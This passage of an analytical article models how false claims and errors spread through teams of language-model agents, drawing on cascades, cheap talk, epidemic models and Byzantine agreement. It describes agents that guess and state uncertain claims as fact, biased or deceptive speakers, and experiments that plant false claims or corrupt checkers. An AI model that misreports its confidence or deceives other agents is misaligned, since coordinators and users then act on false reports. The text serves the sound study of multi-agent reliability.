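| 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

In the last row the coordinator would do better ignoring the agent and earning 0. With a penalty of 4, it should ignore any guessing agent whose $k$ is below 0.6. An agent that knows half the answers and guesses the rest is then worthless, because its guesses lose more than its knowledge gains. It would be worth 0.5 if it admitted what it didn't know.

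The break-even penalty of 1 applies when there are two equally likely answers. With $m$ equally likely answers, a blind guess is worth making only if the penalty for an error is less than $1/(m-1)$ of the gain from a correct answer. For a birthday, that is 1/364. Models selected by tests with no penalty for errors keep guessing when they report to listeners who have much more to lose from an error.

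Real agents often fall somewhere between knowledge and ignorance. A model may be 70 percent confident in an answer, and whether it should give that answer depends on what the listener will do with it. The coordinator has information about the harm a wrong restart would do, which the agent it asks usually lacks. If the 70 percent figure is accurate, receiving it therefore helps the coordinator more than having the agent decide on its behalf. Without such numbers, the listener can use only the agent's overall record. Claude Fable 5.2's record on Artificial Analysis's test was about 79 right answers to 12 wrong ones. At that rate, a listener that acted on every definite answer would break even if the harm from an error were about six and a half times the benefit of a right answer.

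### Counting one report five times

A coordinator that distrusts one agent can ask several. Suppose five agents answer, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837.$$

If only the first agent looked at the logs and the other four repeated its answer, the majority is right exactly when the first agent is, which is 70 percent of the time. If the coordinator treats the five matching answers as independent, it raises the likelihood ratio of 7/3 to the fifth power and gets odds of 69 to 1, or a 98.6 percent chance that the answer is right. It therefore expects an error rate of about 1.4 percent when the actual rate is 30 percent.

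The mistake leads the coordinator to restart a server when it should leave both alone. Since an error loses 4, the coordinator should act only if it is more than 80 percent confident, and one report of accuracy 0.7 doesn't justify that much confidence. But it believes it is 98.6 percent sure, so it restarts a server and loses 0.5 on average each time.

When reports are independent, a decision-maker can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, uses logarithms to turn this multiplication into a sum, so each report adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. A report of accuracy 0.7 adds 0.85, and a copy of it should add nothing. Reports are independent in this sense if, once the truth is known, one doesn't help predict the other. Two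 honest agents will often agree because both saw that server A was down, and that agreement is evidence. If they agree because they read the same faulty log, the second report adds nothing.

A listener can sometimes detect copying by noticing that agents agree too often. Five independent agents that are each right 70 percent of the time are unanimous on only 17 percent of questions. A team that is unanimous nearly every time is either much more accurate than that or not independent, and its accuracy on questions with known answers would show which.

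The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, that each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and that the votes are independent. As the group grows, its accuracy rises toward 100 percent if $p$ is above one half and falls toward zero if $p$ is below one half.

| Voters | Majority right if $p = 0.7$ | Majority right if $p = 0.4$ |
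|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% |

The right-hand column applies to questions with a tempting wrong answer. Five copies of one language model are all likely to give that answer, and asking more copies then makes the result less reliable.

Dependence between voters limits a group's accuracy even when every voter is fairly good. Suppose that half the time all the voters rely on one shared source that is right 70 percent of the time, and the other half they judge independently. A very large group is almost always right when its members judge independently, but is right only 70 percent of the time when they rely on the shared source. Its overall accuracy therefore stays at about 85 percent, however many more voters join.

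The theorem also gives every voter the same weight, which can lower accuracy when some of them know nothing. Suppose two agents have accuracy 0.7 and three toss coins. The majority is right 65 percent of the time, so the coordinator would do better to rely on either informed agent alone. If the three had said "I don't know", the other two would have agreed on 58 percent of questions and been right on 84.5 percent of those. Weighting voters by the logarithms of their likelihood ratios gives coin-tossers a weight of zero. It also lets one agent of accuracy 0.95 outweigh three of accuracy 0.7 who all disagree with it. But a coordinator can do this only if it knows how accurate each agent is on the kind of question it is asking.

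### How a crowd settles on a wrong answer

Condorcet's voters do not see one another's votes. When people decide in turn and can see the earlier decisions, a large group may go wrong even though everyone in it is rational and has independent evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everybody knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

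The second person can work out that the first person's tip favoured A. Her own tip favours B, so the two cancel out, and she chooses A because of the 51 percent odds in its favour. She would have gone to A whatever her tip had been, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred people end up in restaurant A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

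In the same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade. A cascade starts when an individual does best to follow the people ahead, whatever his own information shows. The next person then learns nothing from his decision, so she is in a cascade too.

In a simple case of their model, agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agent has private evidence that is right with probability $p$, and sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If an agent finds the two sides evenly balanced, it follows its own evidence.

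1. The first agent gives the answer its evidence favours.
2. The second agent can infer the first one's evidence. If its own agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two are balanced, and it goes by its own. Either way, its answer reveals its evidence.
3. If the first two answers agree, the third agent follows them even when its own evidence points the other way, because it has two pieces of evidence against one. A cascade has begun.
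4. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out. The third agent is in the first one's position, and the process starts again.

So everything depends on the first pair of agents that agree. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability $p^2$, agrees on the wrong one with probability $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise hands over to the next pair. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2},$$

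which for $p = 0.7$ is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5 percent. Five pairs in a row fail to agree only 1.3 percent of the time, so ten agents are nearly always enough to start a cascade. Adding another thousand leaves the 15.5 percent as it is, because they all repeat what two agents found. The whole crowd is right 84.5 percent of the time, hardly better than five agents who vote without seeing one another's answers, and much worse than twenty-one who do so.

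The figure depends on how undecided agents choose. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, they toss a coin, and by the model's formula the cascade is then wrong 24.7 percent of the time. The second agent's answer is less informative because it may have been a coin toss, but the third agent still does best to follow two matching answers. Banerjee assumed that people follow their own information when in doubt, and he chose this assumption because it minimizes herding. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains the difference in terms of confidence. If the second person slightly overrates her own judgment, she will follow it where a more modest person would toss a coin, and everyone after her benefits.

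Banerjee's full model also includes people with no private information. If an uninformed person chooses first, she picks an option that everyone understands to mean "I don't know". If she chooses later, she copies an earlier choice, because that is the best she can do for herself. The people after her see another vote for that option and cannot tell whether she had any evidence for it.

The crowd fails to learn because each agent sees only the answers of those before it. If it could also see their evidence, even an agent that went along with the majority would add to what later agents know, and a long enough crowd would end up right. A wider choice of answers can also help. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of letting people choose among evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. With evidence of accuracy 0.7, going from three levels to five reduces the typical final error from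 0.5 to less than 0.2, but with evidence of accuracy 0.51, even 49 levels are no better than three.

The order in which agents speak also matters. If the first agent is right 71 percent of the time and all the others 70 percent, the second agent defers to the first, and so does every agent after it. The crowd is then right 71 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent if the first agent were also right 70 percent of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from deferring to their elders. A team of agents does the opposite when its strongest model always answers first.

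Cascades among rational agents are easy to break because each agent knows how little evidence is behind them. If the first two agents in the model above agreed, the hundredth realises that it is following two pieces of evidence and 97 imitations. If somebody then publishes one new piece of evidence of the same quality that points the other way, the next agent whose own evidence also points that way will stop following the others. By contrast, an agent that counts every answer as independent evidence puts the odds that the answer is right at almost 4,800 to 1 after ten identical answers, and would need ten contrary reports to return to even odds. Experiments on conformity can test how far language models behave like either of these agents.

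### Speakers who want something

The agents discussed so far had no stake in what the listener did. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and they have studied when such messages are worth hearing from a self-interested speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the answer with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. The company has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she tells the truth about her ability and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the claim carries no information.

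Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose Sally wants the company to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, so that it pays her more, but not so capable that it gives her work she can't do. Her true ability is $t$, she wants the company to believe it is $t + b$, and both sides know the bias $b$. An exact claim from her can't be credible, because if the company subtracts some amount from whatever she says, she will add that amount to her claim.

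Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker's vague claims can be credible even when exact claims would not be. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. The truth $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener picks a number and loses the square of its distance from $t$, while the speaker loses the square of its distance from $t + b$.

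Suppose there are two messages, "low" for values up to some cutoff $x$ and "high" for values above it. A listener who hears "low" picks the middle of that interval, $x/2$, and one who hears "high" picks $(1+x)/2$. A speaker exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so the number she wants, $x + b$, has to lie halfway between them:

$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

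The cutoff is above zero only if the bias $b$ is less than 1/4. With a larger bias, the speaker would say "high" whatever the truth was, and the listener would learn nothing.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener picks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker whose true value is 0.25 would like the listener to pick 0.35. She can exaggerate only by saying "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low".

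A smaller bias allows more messages. Wolitzky's equation implies that each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. With a bias of 0.02, there can be as many as five intervals, with lengths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The speaker can be quite precise about low values, because she has no wish to claim them falsely, and is vaguest about high ones. Sobel and Crawford also showed that the listener does better the closer the two sides' interests are, if they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof of the theorem and supplied a correct one.

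There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling. The listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to choose one message over another. The messages then carry no information, and the listener is right to ignore them. The promises that Shi and colleagues assigned to GPT-5 in the common-pool game come close to babbling, since its moves seem to have been unrelated to them. Farrell and Rabin think people with a common language and compatible interests rarely end up babbling. Such people start from the literal meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

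Distrust can also increase a listener's losses. With a bias of 0.1, a listener who ignores the speaker loses 0.083 on average, and one who hears "low" or "high" in equilibrium loses 0.031. A credulous listener, who accepts whatever number the speaker names, loses at most 0.01, because the speaker exaggerates by only 0.1. So when the bias is small, believing the speaker can work better than the careful reading that both sides' incentives support. Once the bias passes about 0.29, believing her is worse than ignoring her, and a credulous listener cannot tell when that is the case.

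Even a speaker with a completely one-sided interest can be informative if there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and wants only to make a sale. Praising both would be useless, but she has no reason to lie about which is better, because she gains the same from selling either. If the buyer's values for the two products and for keeping his money are all random numbers between 0 and 1, he buys with probability 1/2 when she says nothing and 2/3 when she names the better product, and both buyer and seller are better off when she names it. A coordinator may therefore learn more from an agent with an interest in looking competent by asking which of its two results is weaker than by asking whether its work is good.

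A second speaker can also help. If two speakers know the truth and the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way they both dislike, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. Wolitzky warns that this condition is not always realistic. The equilibrium also requires that the speakers cannot agree on a story beforehand, but two copies of one model may tell the same story without any agreement.

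Agents working on the same task should have the same interests, in which case this theory predicts honest and exact reports. Their interests diverge when training or instructions reward an agent for something other than the result, such as a satisfied customer or a clean record. The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and that the listener knows the speaker's bias. But an agent that never opened the logs has no private information to report, and nobody tells a coordinator how large its workers' biases are, so it has to learn them from experience.

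### Learning whom to trust

Trpin and colleagues simulated a listener who does this. A magician picks one of eleven coins, which land heads with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. He tosses it 500 times and predicts the result before each toss. The listener sees every toss and tries to work out which coin it is. In the simplest version, the magician always predicts the less likely side. If the coin always lands heads, predicting "tails" is an outright lie. If it lands heads 80 percent of the time, the same prediction is a partial lie, which the researchers define as a statement that the speaker thinks is more likely false than true, without being certain. If the coin is fair, either prediction is closer to Frankfurt's bullshit.

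The player starts out neutral and updates her trust $\tau$ after every toss:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct predictions} + 1}{\text{all predictions} + 2}$$

She then uses this trust, $\tau$, to interpret the next prediction. For a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, she takes the chance of hearing "tails" to be $\tau(1-q) + (1-\tau)q$. If her trust is close to 1, she treats the prediction almost like a toss she has seen, and if it is close to 0, almost like a toss that landed the other way. At 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for every coin, so she ignores the magician.

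On average over a thousand runs for each setting, outright lies did little lasting damage to the accuracy of the player's beliefs, because her trust quickly fell towards zero and she took each lie as evidence for the opposite. Predictions about a fair coin also did little damage, because her trust stayed near 0.5. The damage was greatest between these two cases, when the coin landed heads about 70 or 80 percent of the time. Trpin and colleagues explain that with these coins the magician is right often enough to confuse a player who treats his statements as close to the opposite of the truth.

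When the player is facing the 0.8 coin, the prediction "tails" comes true one time in five, so her trust settles at about 0.2. At that level, she puts the chance of hearing "tails" at 0.68 if the coin is the 0.8 coin and at 0.74 if it is the 0.9 coin. Each "tails" therefore raises the odds of the 0.9 coin against the 0.8 coin by about 9 percent. The tosses favour the 0.8 coin by only about 4.5 percent a round on average, so she gradually becomes convinced that she is facing the 0.9 coin.

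This looks like double counting again. The magician says "tails" every time, whatever the coin does. A player who understood his rule would learn from the first prediction that the coin favours heads, and nothing from the other 499, but the player in the simulation treats each one as new evidence. Other results of the simulation fit this reading. In one variation, the magician secretly tosses the coin first and then predicts the opposite of what he saw, so each prediction gives the player some new information. She then always came to consider the right coin more likely than not. When the magician kept naming the less likely side, she failed to do so in 19 percent of cases.

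A magician who sincerely names the more likely side every time does nearly as much damage as the liar, so dishonesty may not be the main cause. With the 0.8 coin, trust then settles at 0.8, and "heads" pushes the player towards the 0.9 coin as "tails" did before. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should assert outright only what they are highly confident of. For agents that pass on a claim as fact when they are 70 or 80 percent sure, this conclusion matters more than the main result about lies.

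The player usually had the most accurate beliefs overall when she ignored the magician. But listening to him got her to the right coin sooner in more than 70 percent of cases, so a player in a hurry might accept the risk. The effect also faded when the magician lied only some of the time, because her trust then stayed near 0.5. When the player trusted him by default for the first 10 to 50 rounds, medium lies were still the most damaging.

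Unlike most agents, the player sees the coin land after every prediction. An analyst agent that receives a cost figure may never find out whether the figure was right, and then it has no basis for adjusting its trust in the researcher. Trpin and colleagues point out that a clever liar could exploit this by telling the truth when the listener can check and lying only when she can't. Her trust would stay high while her beliefs got worse. An agent that isn't trying to deceive could produce the same pattern if it is accurate on common facts that other agents also know and guesses at rare ones.

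## Mathematical models of how a false claim spreads between agents

Trpin and colleagues' player keeps her conclusions to herself. An agent in a pipeline passes its conclusions on, and the next agent has to treat them as a report in turn. Suppose ten agents work one after another, and each has a 5 percent chance of making an error. If the final result is right only when every step is right, it is right with probability

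$$0.95^{10} = 0.599.$$

Now suppose the agents merely relay a yes-or-no fact, such as whether server A is down, and each one reverses it by mistake 5 percent of the time. A second reversal undoes the first, so the last agent is right whenever the number of reversals is even. The probability of that is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^{10}}{2} = 0.674.$$

Each handover removes a tenth of the message's remaining advantage in accuracy over a coin toss. After one handover, hearing "A is down" multiplies the listener's odds that A is down by 19. After ten, it multiplies them by about 2. Errors in a cost figure are less likely to cancel out than errors in a yes-or-no message, because a second error is very unlikely to restore the true number.

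Both results follow from one rule. Let $x_t$ be the chance that the claim is wrong after $t$ steps, $e$ the chance that an agent spoils a right claim, and $c$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,x_t + e\,(1-x_t)$$

With $c = 0$ this gives 0.599, and with $c = e$ it gives the relay, where only an accidental reversal corrects a false claim. Deliberate checking raises $c$ above $e$.

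| Chance of repairing a wrong claim | Right after ten steps | Right after very many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 67.4% | 50% |
| 20% | 81.1% | 80% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

In a long line of agents, catching even one inherited error in five makes a large difference. The figure of 0.599 (0.95^10) assumes that no agent catches any inherited errors and that errors are independent. If all ten agents are copies of one model and fail on the same 5 percent of tasks, the whole line is right 95 percent of the time. Shared weaknesses therefore make a line of agents more reliable than multiplying their individual accuracies suggests, although they make a majority vote less reliable.

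### Treating a claim like an infection

In many teams, the agents are not arranged in a line and read one another's output repeatedly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how a single false claim spreads through any arrangement of agents, much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. They count an agent as adopting the claim if its output asserts the claim or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it does not count.

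The model follows $s_i(t)$, the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. Each round has three parts.

1. A colleague $j$ who holds the claim passes it on to agent $i$ with probability $\beta$. Since $j$ holds it with probability $s_j(t)$, this colleague fails to pass it on with probability $1 - \beta s_j(t)$.
2. Multiplying these terms over all the colleagues whose messages $i$ reads gives the chance that none of them passes it on. One minus the product is the chance that at least one does.
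3. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability $\delta$, the recovery rate. This covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

Together they give

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

With $\beta = 0.37$, an agent that reads one colleague who holds the claim adopts it 37 percent of the time, and an agent that reads three such colleagues adopts it 75 percent of the time. The formula treats the three as independent even if two of them are only repeating the third, so agents in this model can count one report several times. The same mistake made the coordinator overconfident about its five matching answers.

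The claim's coverage is the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents. Xie and colleagues say that a system has reached false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

While the claim is still rare, the bracket is approximately $\beta$ times the sum of the colleagues' probabilities. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by a fixed table of numbers, and the claim spreads if

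$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $A$ records which agents read which, and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius. Suppose each agent starts with a number and, in each round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. Its values for five agents are as follows.

- All-to-all: Every agent reads four others. If all start with 1, all have 4 after one round and 16 after two, so the spectral radius is 4.
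- Hub and workers, reading each other: The hub's number goes to four workers, and in the next round the hub adds up all four copies. Its number has grown fourfold in two rounds, or by a factor of 2 per round.
- One-way chain: Each number moves one place along and drops off the end. After five rounds nothing is left, so the spectral radius is 0.

Suppose the agents in both teams are equally gullible, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.3. A false claim that few agents hold at first will spread in the all-to-all team, because $0.1 \times 4$ is more than 0.3, but die out in the team with a hub, because $0.1 \times 2$ is less than 0.3.

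### Tests of the infection model

Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | $\beta\,\rho(A)$ | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and workers | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| All-to-all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
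| Chain with some links in both directions | 0.85 | 0.02 | depends on the links drawn | 82.3% |

The curves fit closely, but the trials tracked the spread of a random, meaningless codeword rather than a false claim. The researchers chose a codeword to get a clean signal, and they counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact string. A codeword contradicts nothing an agent knows, so agents have no reason to reject it, and we would expect recovery rates close to zero. The fits show how readily agents copy text from one another, which is an upper limit on how readily they come to rely on that text.

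When Xie and colleagues fitted the same equation to logs of runs with harmful false claims, the average squared error was about fifteen times as large. The fitted $\beta$ also differed between two frameworks with the same hub-and-worker arrangement, at 0.22 for one and 0.47 for the other. So $\beta$ depends on the software and the claim as well as on how the agents are connected.

A second test used a more realistic error. The researchers ran teams of three or four agents in each of six popular software frameworks and gave the entry agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, the notice eventually affected every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it affected 89.2 percent of agents on average. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, which did not stop the spread. In chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In teams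 with a hub, it spread to all the workers once the hub had adopted it. In teams where every agent communicated with every other, it reached all of them within three steps.

These numbers probably overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because the researchers wrote the notice into the entry agent's system instructions, which models learn to obey. When they instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the team's final product in almost no runs for most combinations of framework and task, but in 46.7 percent of runs for one combination.

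Xie and colleagues compared errors planted at the hub with errors planted at a worker in two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error at the hub affected 100 percent of the system in both frameworks, while an error at a worker affected 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. These teams had four agents, so if the percentages are shares of agents, a single affected worker would count as 25 percent. Both worker figures are lower than that, so many of the errors planted at a worker apparently never reached even that worker's own output. This may be partly because LangGraph's hub runs only the workers it selects.

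The equation explains only some of this gap. In a team of four, it predicts that a claim at the hub affects early growth about 1.7 times as much as a claim at a worker, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. It also predicts that if recovery is close to zero, as in the codeword trials, a worker's claim will eventually reach the hub and then everybody else. The equation uses the same $\beta$ for every link, even though workers take orders from the hub and the hub can ignore what they report. A more realistic model would use separate measurements for each agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does this by combining measurements of how each agent responds to errors into a prediction for the whole system. Across several models and workflows, its predictions captured where errors spread more or less strongly.

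### Why a claim gets through a one-way chain

The codeword reached 92 percent coverage in the one-way chain, although such a chain should be safe under the growth condition. Its spectral radius is 0, so $\beta\,\rho(A)$ is below any positive recovery rate, however high $\beta$ is.

The condition describes the long run, when a claim can return to agents that have already passed it on and multiply again. The codeword can't multiply in a chain, because a chain has no loops, but it can still get through the four handovers in a chain of five agents. If the first agent keeps the codeword and each handover succeeds with probability 0.92 per round, the codeword advances $4 \times 0.92 = 3.68$ places on average in four rounds, which brings the average number of agents reached to 4.68 out of five, or 94 percent. The fitted recovery rate of 0.005 is much too small to stop it in that time.

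In a longer pipeline where every agent works only once, a claim that passes each handover with probability 0.92 reaches the tenth agent 47 percent of the time. Even in an endless pipeline, the claim affects only about 12.5 agents on average before it dies out. The growth condition therefore correctly predicts that a chain cannot sustain a false claim forever. But a pipeline's user cares about whether the claim reaches the last agent, and most pipelines are short. For short pipelines, the repair rule given earlier, with its chance $c$ of catching an error at each step, is more useful.

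The fit also calls for caution because the researchers started every agent in the equation at the average coverage observed after the first round, instead of placing the codeword at the first agent. The fitted curve therefore reproduces the total but doesn't trace the codeword's path along the chain, and the value of 0.92 isn't a measured success rate for a handover. The chain with extra links had lower coverage than the plain chain, although in the model an extra link can only help a claim spread. With 20 trials, this difference may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues describe their growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

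### Errors that grow below the threshold

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reaches almost the same condition by another route. Instead of following one claim, the model follows $H(t)$, the list of every agent's share of false or unsupported claims in round $t$:

$$H(t+1) = P\,H(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The entries of $P$ describe how strongly each agent's errors carry over to each of the others. They are larger when the speaker is confident or has a central position, and when the two agents already agree. The last term, $\varepsilon(t)$, stands for new errors. Inherited errors die out if the spectral radius of $P$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If $P$ contains only copying and recovery as Xie and colleagues model them, this condition is the same as theirs.

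Jamshidi ran six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, through five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. Without interference, the agents' total error rate fell slightly, to 0.94 times its first-round value. It rose only when Jamshidi planted false claims or corrupted the checker. The table gives the results under these attacks. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average row sum of $P$ and estimates how many further errors one error causes.

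| Arrangement | Growth in errors over five rounds | Reproduction number | Average number of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| All-to-all | 1.37 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| A few well-connected agents | 1.45 | 1.21 | 5.6 |

The term for new errors can explain why errors grew in the ring even though its reproduction number was below 1. Suppose each agent passes on 80 percent of the team's error rate and adds new errors amounting to 2 percent of its claims. A team that starts with an error rate of 5 percent then rises to 10 percent and stays there, because at that level each round removes as many errors as it adds. A reproduction number below 1 keeps errors from growing without limit, but they may still settle at too high a level.

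A team's error rate can grow from round to round and still be lower than a single agent's. The undefended team's error rate was 8.2 percent after one round, 11.8 percent after five and 16.1 percent after ten, compared with 13.1 percent for one model working alone. The team was therefore still more accurate than the single model after five rounds, but less accurate after ten. These figures deserve only moderate weight, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives a reproduction number of 0.34 without attack and another gives 0.04, and the list of models changes between tables.

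### Corrections that arrive too late

In the models so far, stronger correction always helps. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies checkers that need several rounds to look something up, so that their corrections refer to what the team believed earlier. In the simplest case of Itkin's equation, the error in the team's estimate changes by

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-d},$$

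where $k$ is the strength of the correction and $d$ the delay in rounds. Suppose a team has long overestimated a cost by 10 million dollars, and a checker with a delay of two rounds corrects it with strength 0.8. The error then goes from 10 to 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. The checker keeps subtracting for an error that the team has already removed, then overcompensates in the other direction, and the swings get larger. With strength 0.3, the error goes from 10 to 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3 and −2.6, and then settles towards zero.

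The error dies out only if $k$ stays below

$$2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}.$$

| Delay in rounds | Correction strength at which swings stop dying out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

In the full model, agents also move towards their neighbours' estimates, and some agents hold the true value and pull the others towards it. If messages between agents take as long as the checks do, the strengths of the two pulls add up, and their sum has to stay below the limit. Itkin also includes faulty agents that push the estimate in one direction every round. Correction can reduce the resulting error but not eliminate it. If the push is 1 million dollars a round, a single estimate under correction of strength $k$ settles at an error of $1/k$ million dollars. With a delay of two rounds, $k$ can't exceed 0.618, so the remaining error is at least about 1.6 million dollars.

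Itkin tested six models on eight questions with numerical answers. A program outside the models calculated a correction of strength 0.5 and passed it to the agents. With a delay of five rounds, where 0.5 is above the limit, the team's average estimate went clearly above and below the truth in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, this happened in 4 percent of runs for one model and never for the others. But because the prompt told the agents to follow the program's suggestion and not to use their own knowledge, the experiment shows only that agents can carry out the equation when told to, not whether real checkers follow it.

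A more natural test found no clear effect from delaying a verifier's comments. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four others fixed to always give wrong answers, and the verifier commented either immediately or five rounds late. On one set of questions, the agents matched the reference answer 59.8 percent of the time without the delay and 61.2 percent with it. On the other set, they matched it 78.1 and 79.1 percent of the time. Itkin couldn't determine whether the delay made the errors fluctuate more or less, mostly because the agents often declined to answer.

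Oscillation may depend on the kind of answer, since an estimate can be too high and then too low, but an agent that names the wrong city can't overshoot the right one. Itkin warns that this alone doesn't rule out oscillation, because a team could keep correcting an error and adopting it again if the error's source remains active. When teams work with quantities such as costs or forecasts, a checker should say which version of the estimate it examined, so that nobody applies the same correction twice.

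### Liars who tell each agent something different

Itkin's faulty agents always push the same way, but a liar can do more damage by telling different agents different things. Computer scientists studied this case long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, describes generals around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that the loyal generals can always reach agreement only if there are more than $3f$ generals in total, where $f$ is the number of traitors, so one traitor requires at least four generals and two require at least seven.

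If one of three agents is lying, an honest agent cannot always work out which one. Suppose a coordinator tells two workers which server to restart, and the workers compare what they heard. The first worker was told "A", but the second says it was told "B". Either the coordinator gave them different orders or the second worker is lying, and the first worker cannot tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases.

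With a third worker, the honest workers can agree even if one agent lies, by exchanging what they heard and following the majority. If the coordinator lies by telling two workers "A" and the third "B", all three end up with two votes for A and one for B, so they all restart A. If a worker lies, each honest worker has the coordinator's true order, the same order from the other honest worker, and at most one false report, so the majority matches what the coordinator said.

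Neither case depends on whether A is the server that failed. The theorem guarantees that honest agents end up with the same order, and that it is the coordinator's order if the coordinator is honest. If an honest coordinator has misread the logs, the procedure makes every honest worker restart the wrong server. An unfounded claim meets all the requirements as long as its sender repeats it consistently.

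The bound also assumes that at most $f$ agents are faulty. Ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, but if all ten are copies of one model, a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. The bound applies only when an agent can misquote a message without detection. If agents use unforgeable signatures, a worker can't invent an order from the coordinator, and agreement is possible with any number of faulty agents. The receiver still has to check whether a signed claim is true, because the signature only establishes who made it.

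### Do some team structures multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams under a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. The last column of the table shows each structure's average failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

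| Structure | Reported error amplification | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All-to-all discussion | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator with some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues estimate the amplification factor of 17.2 from the text that agents produce while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. It can't mean 17.2 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already fails on 53.4 percent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues give a separate ratio for failed tasks of about 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates imply a ratio even closer to 1 for most team structures.

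The figure also does not measure how false claims spread, because the independent agents never exchange messages. Each sends its result to a final step that joins the results without comparing them, so no agent can adopt another's mistake.

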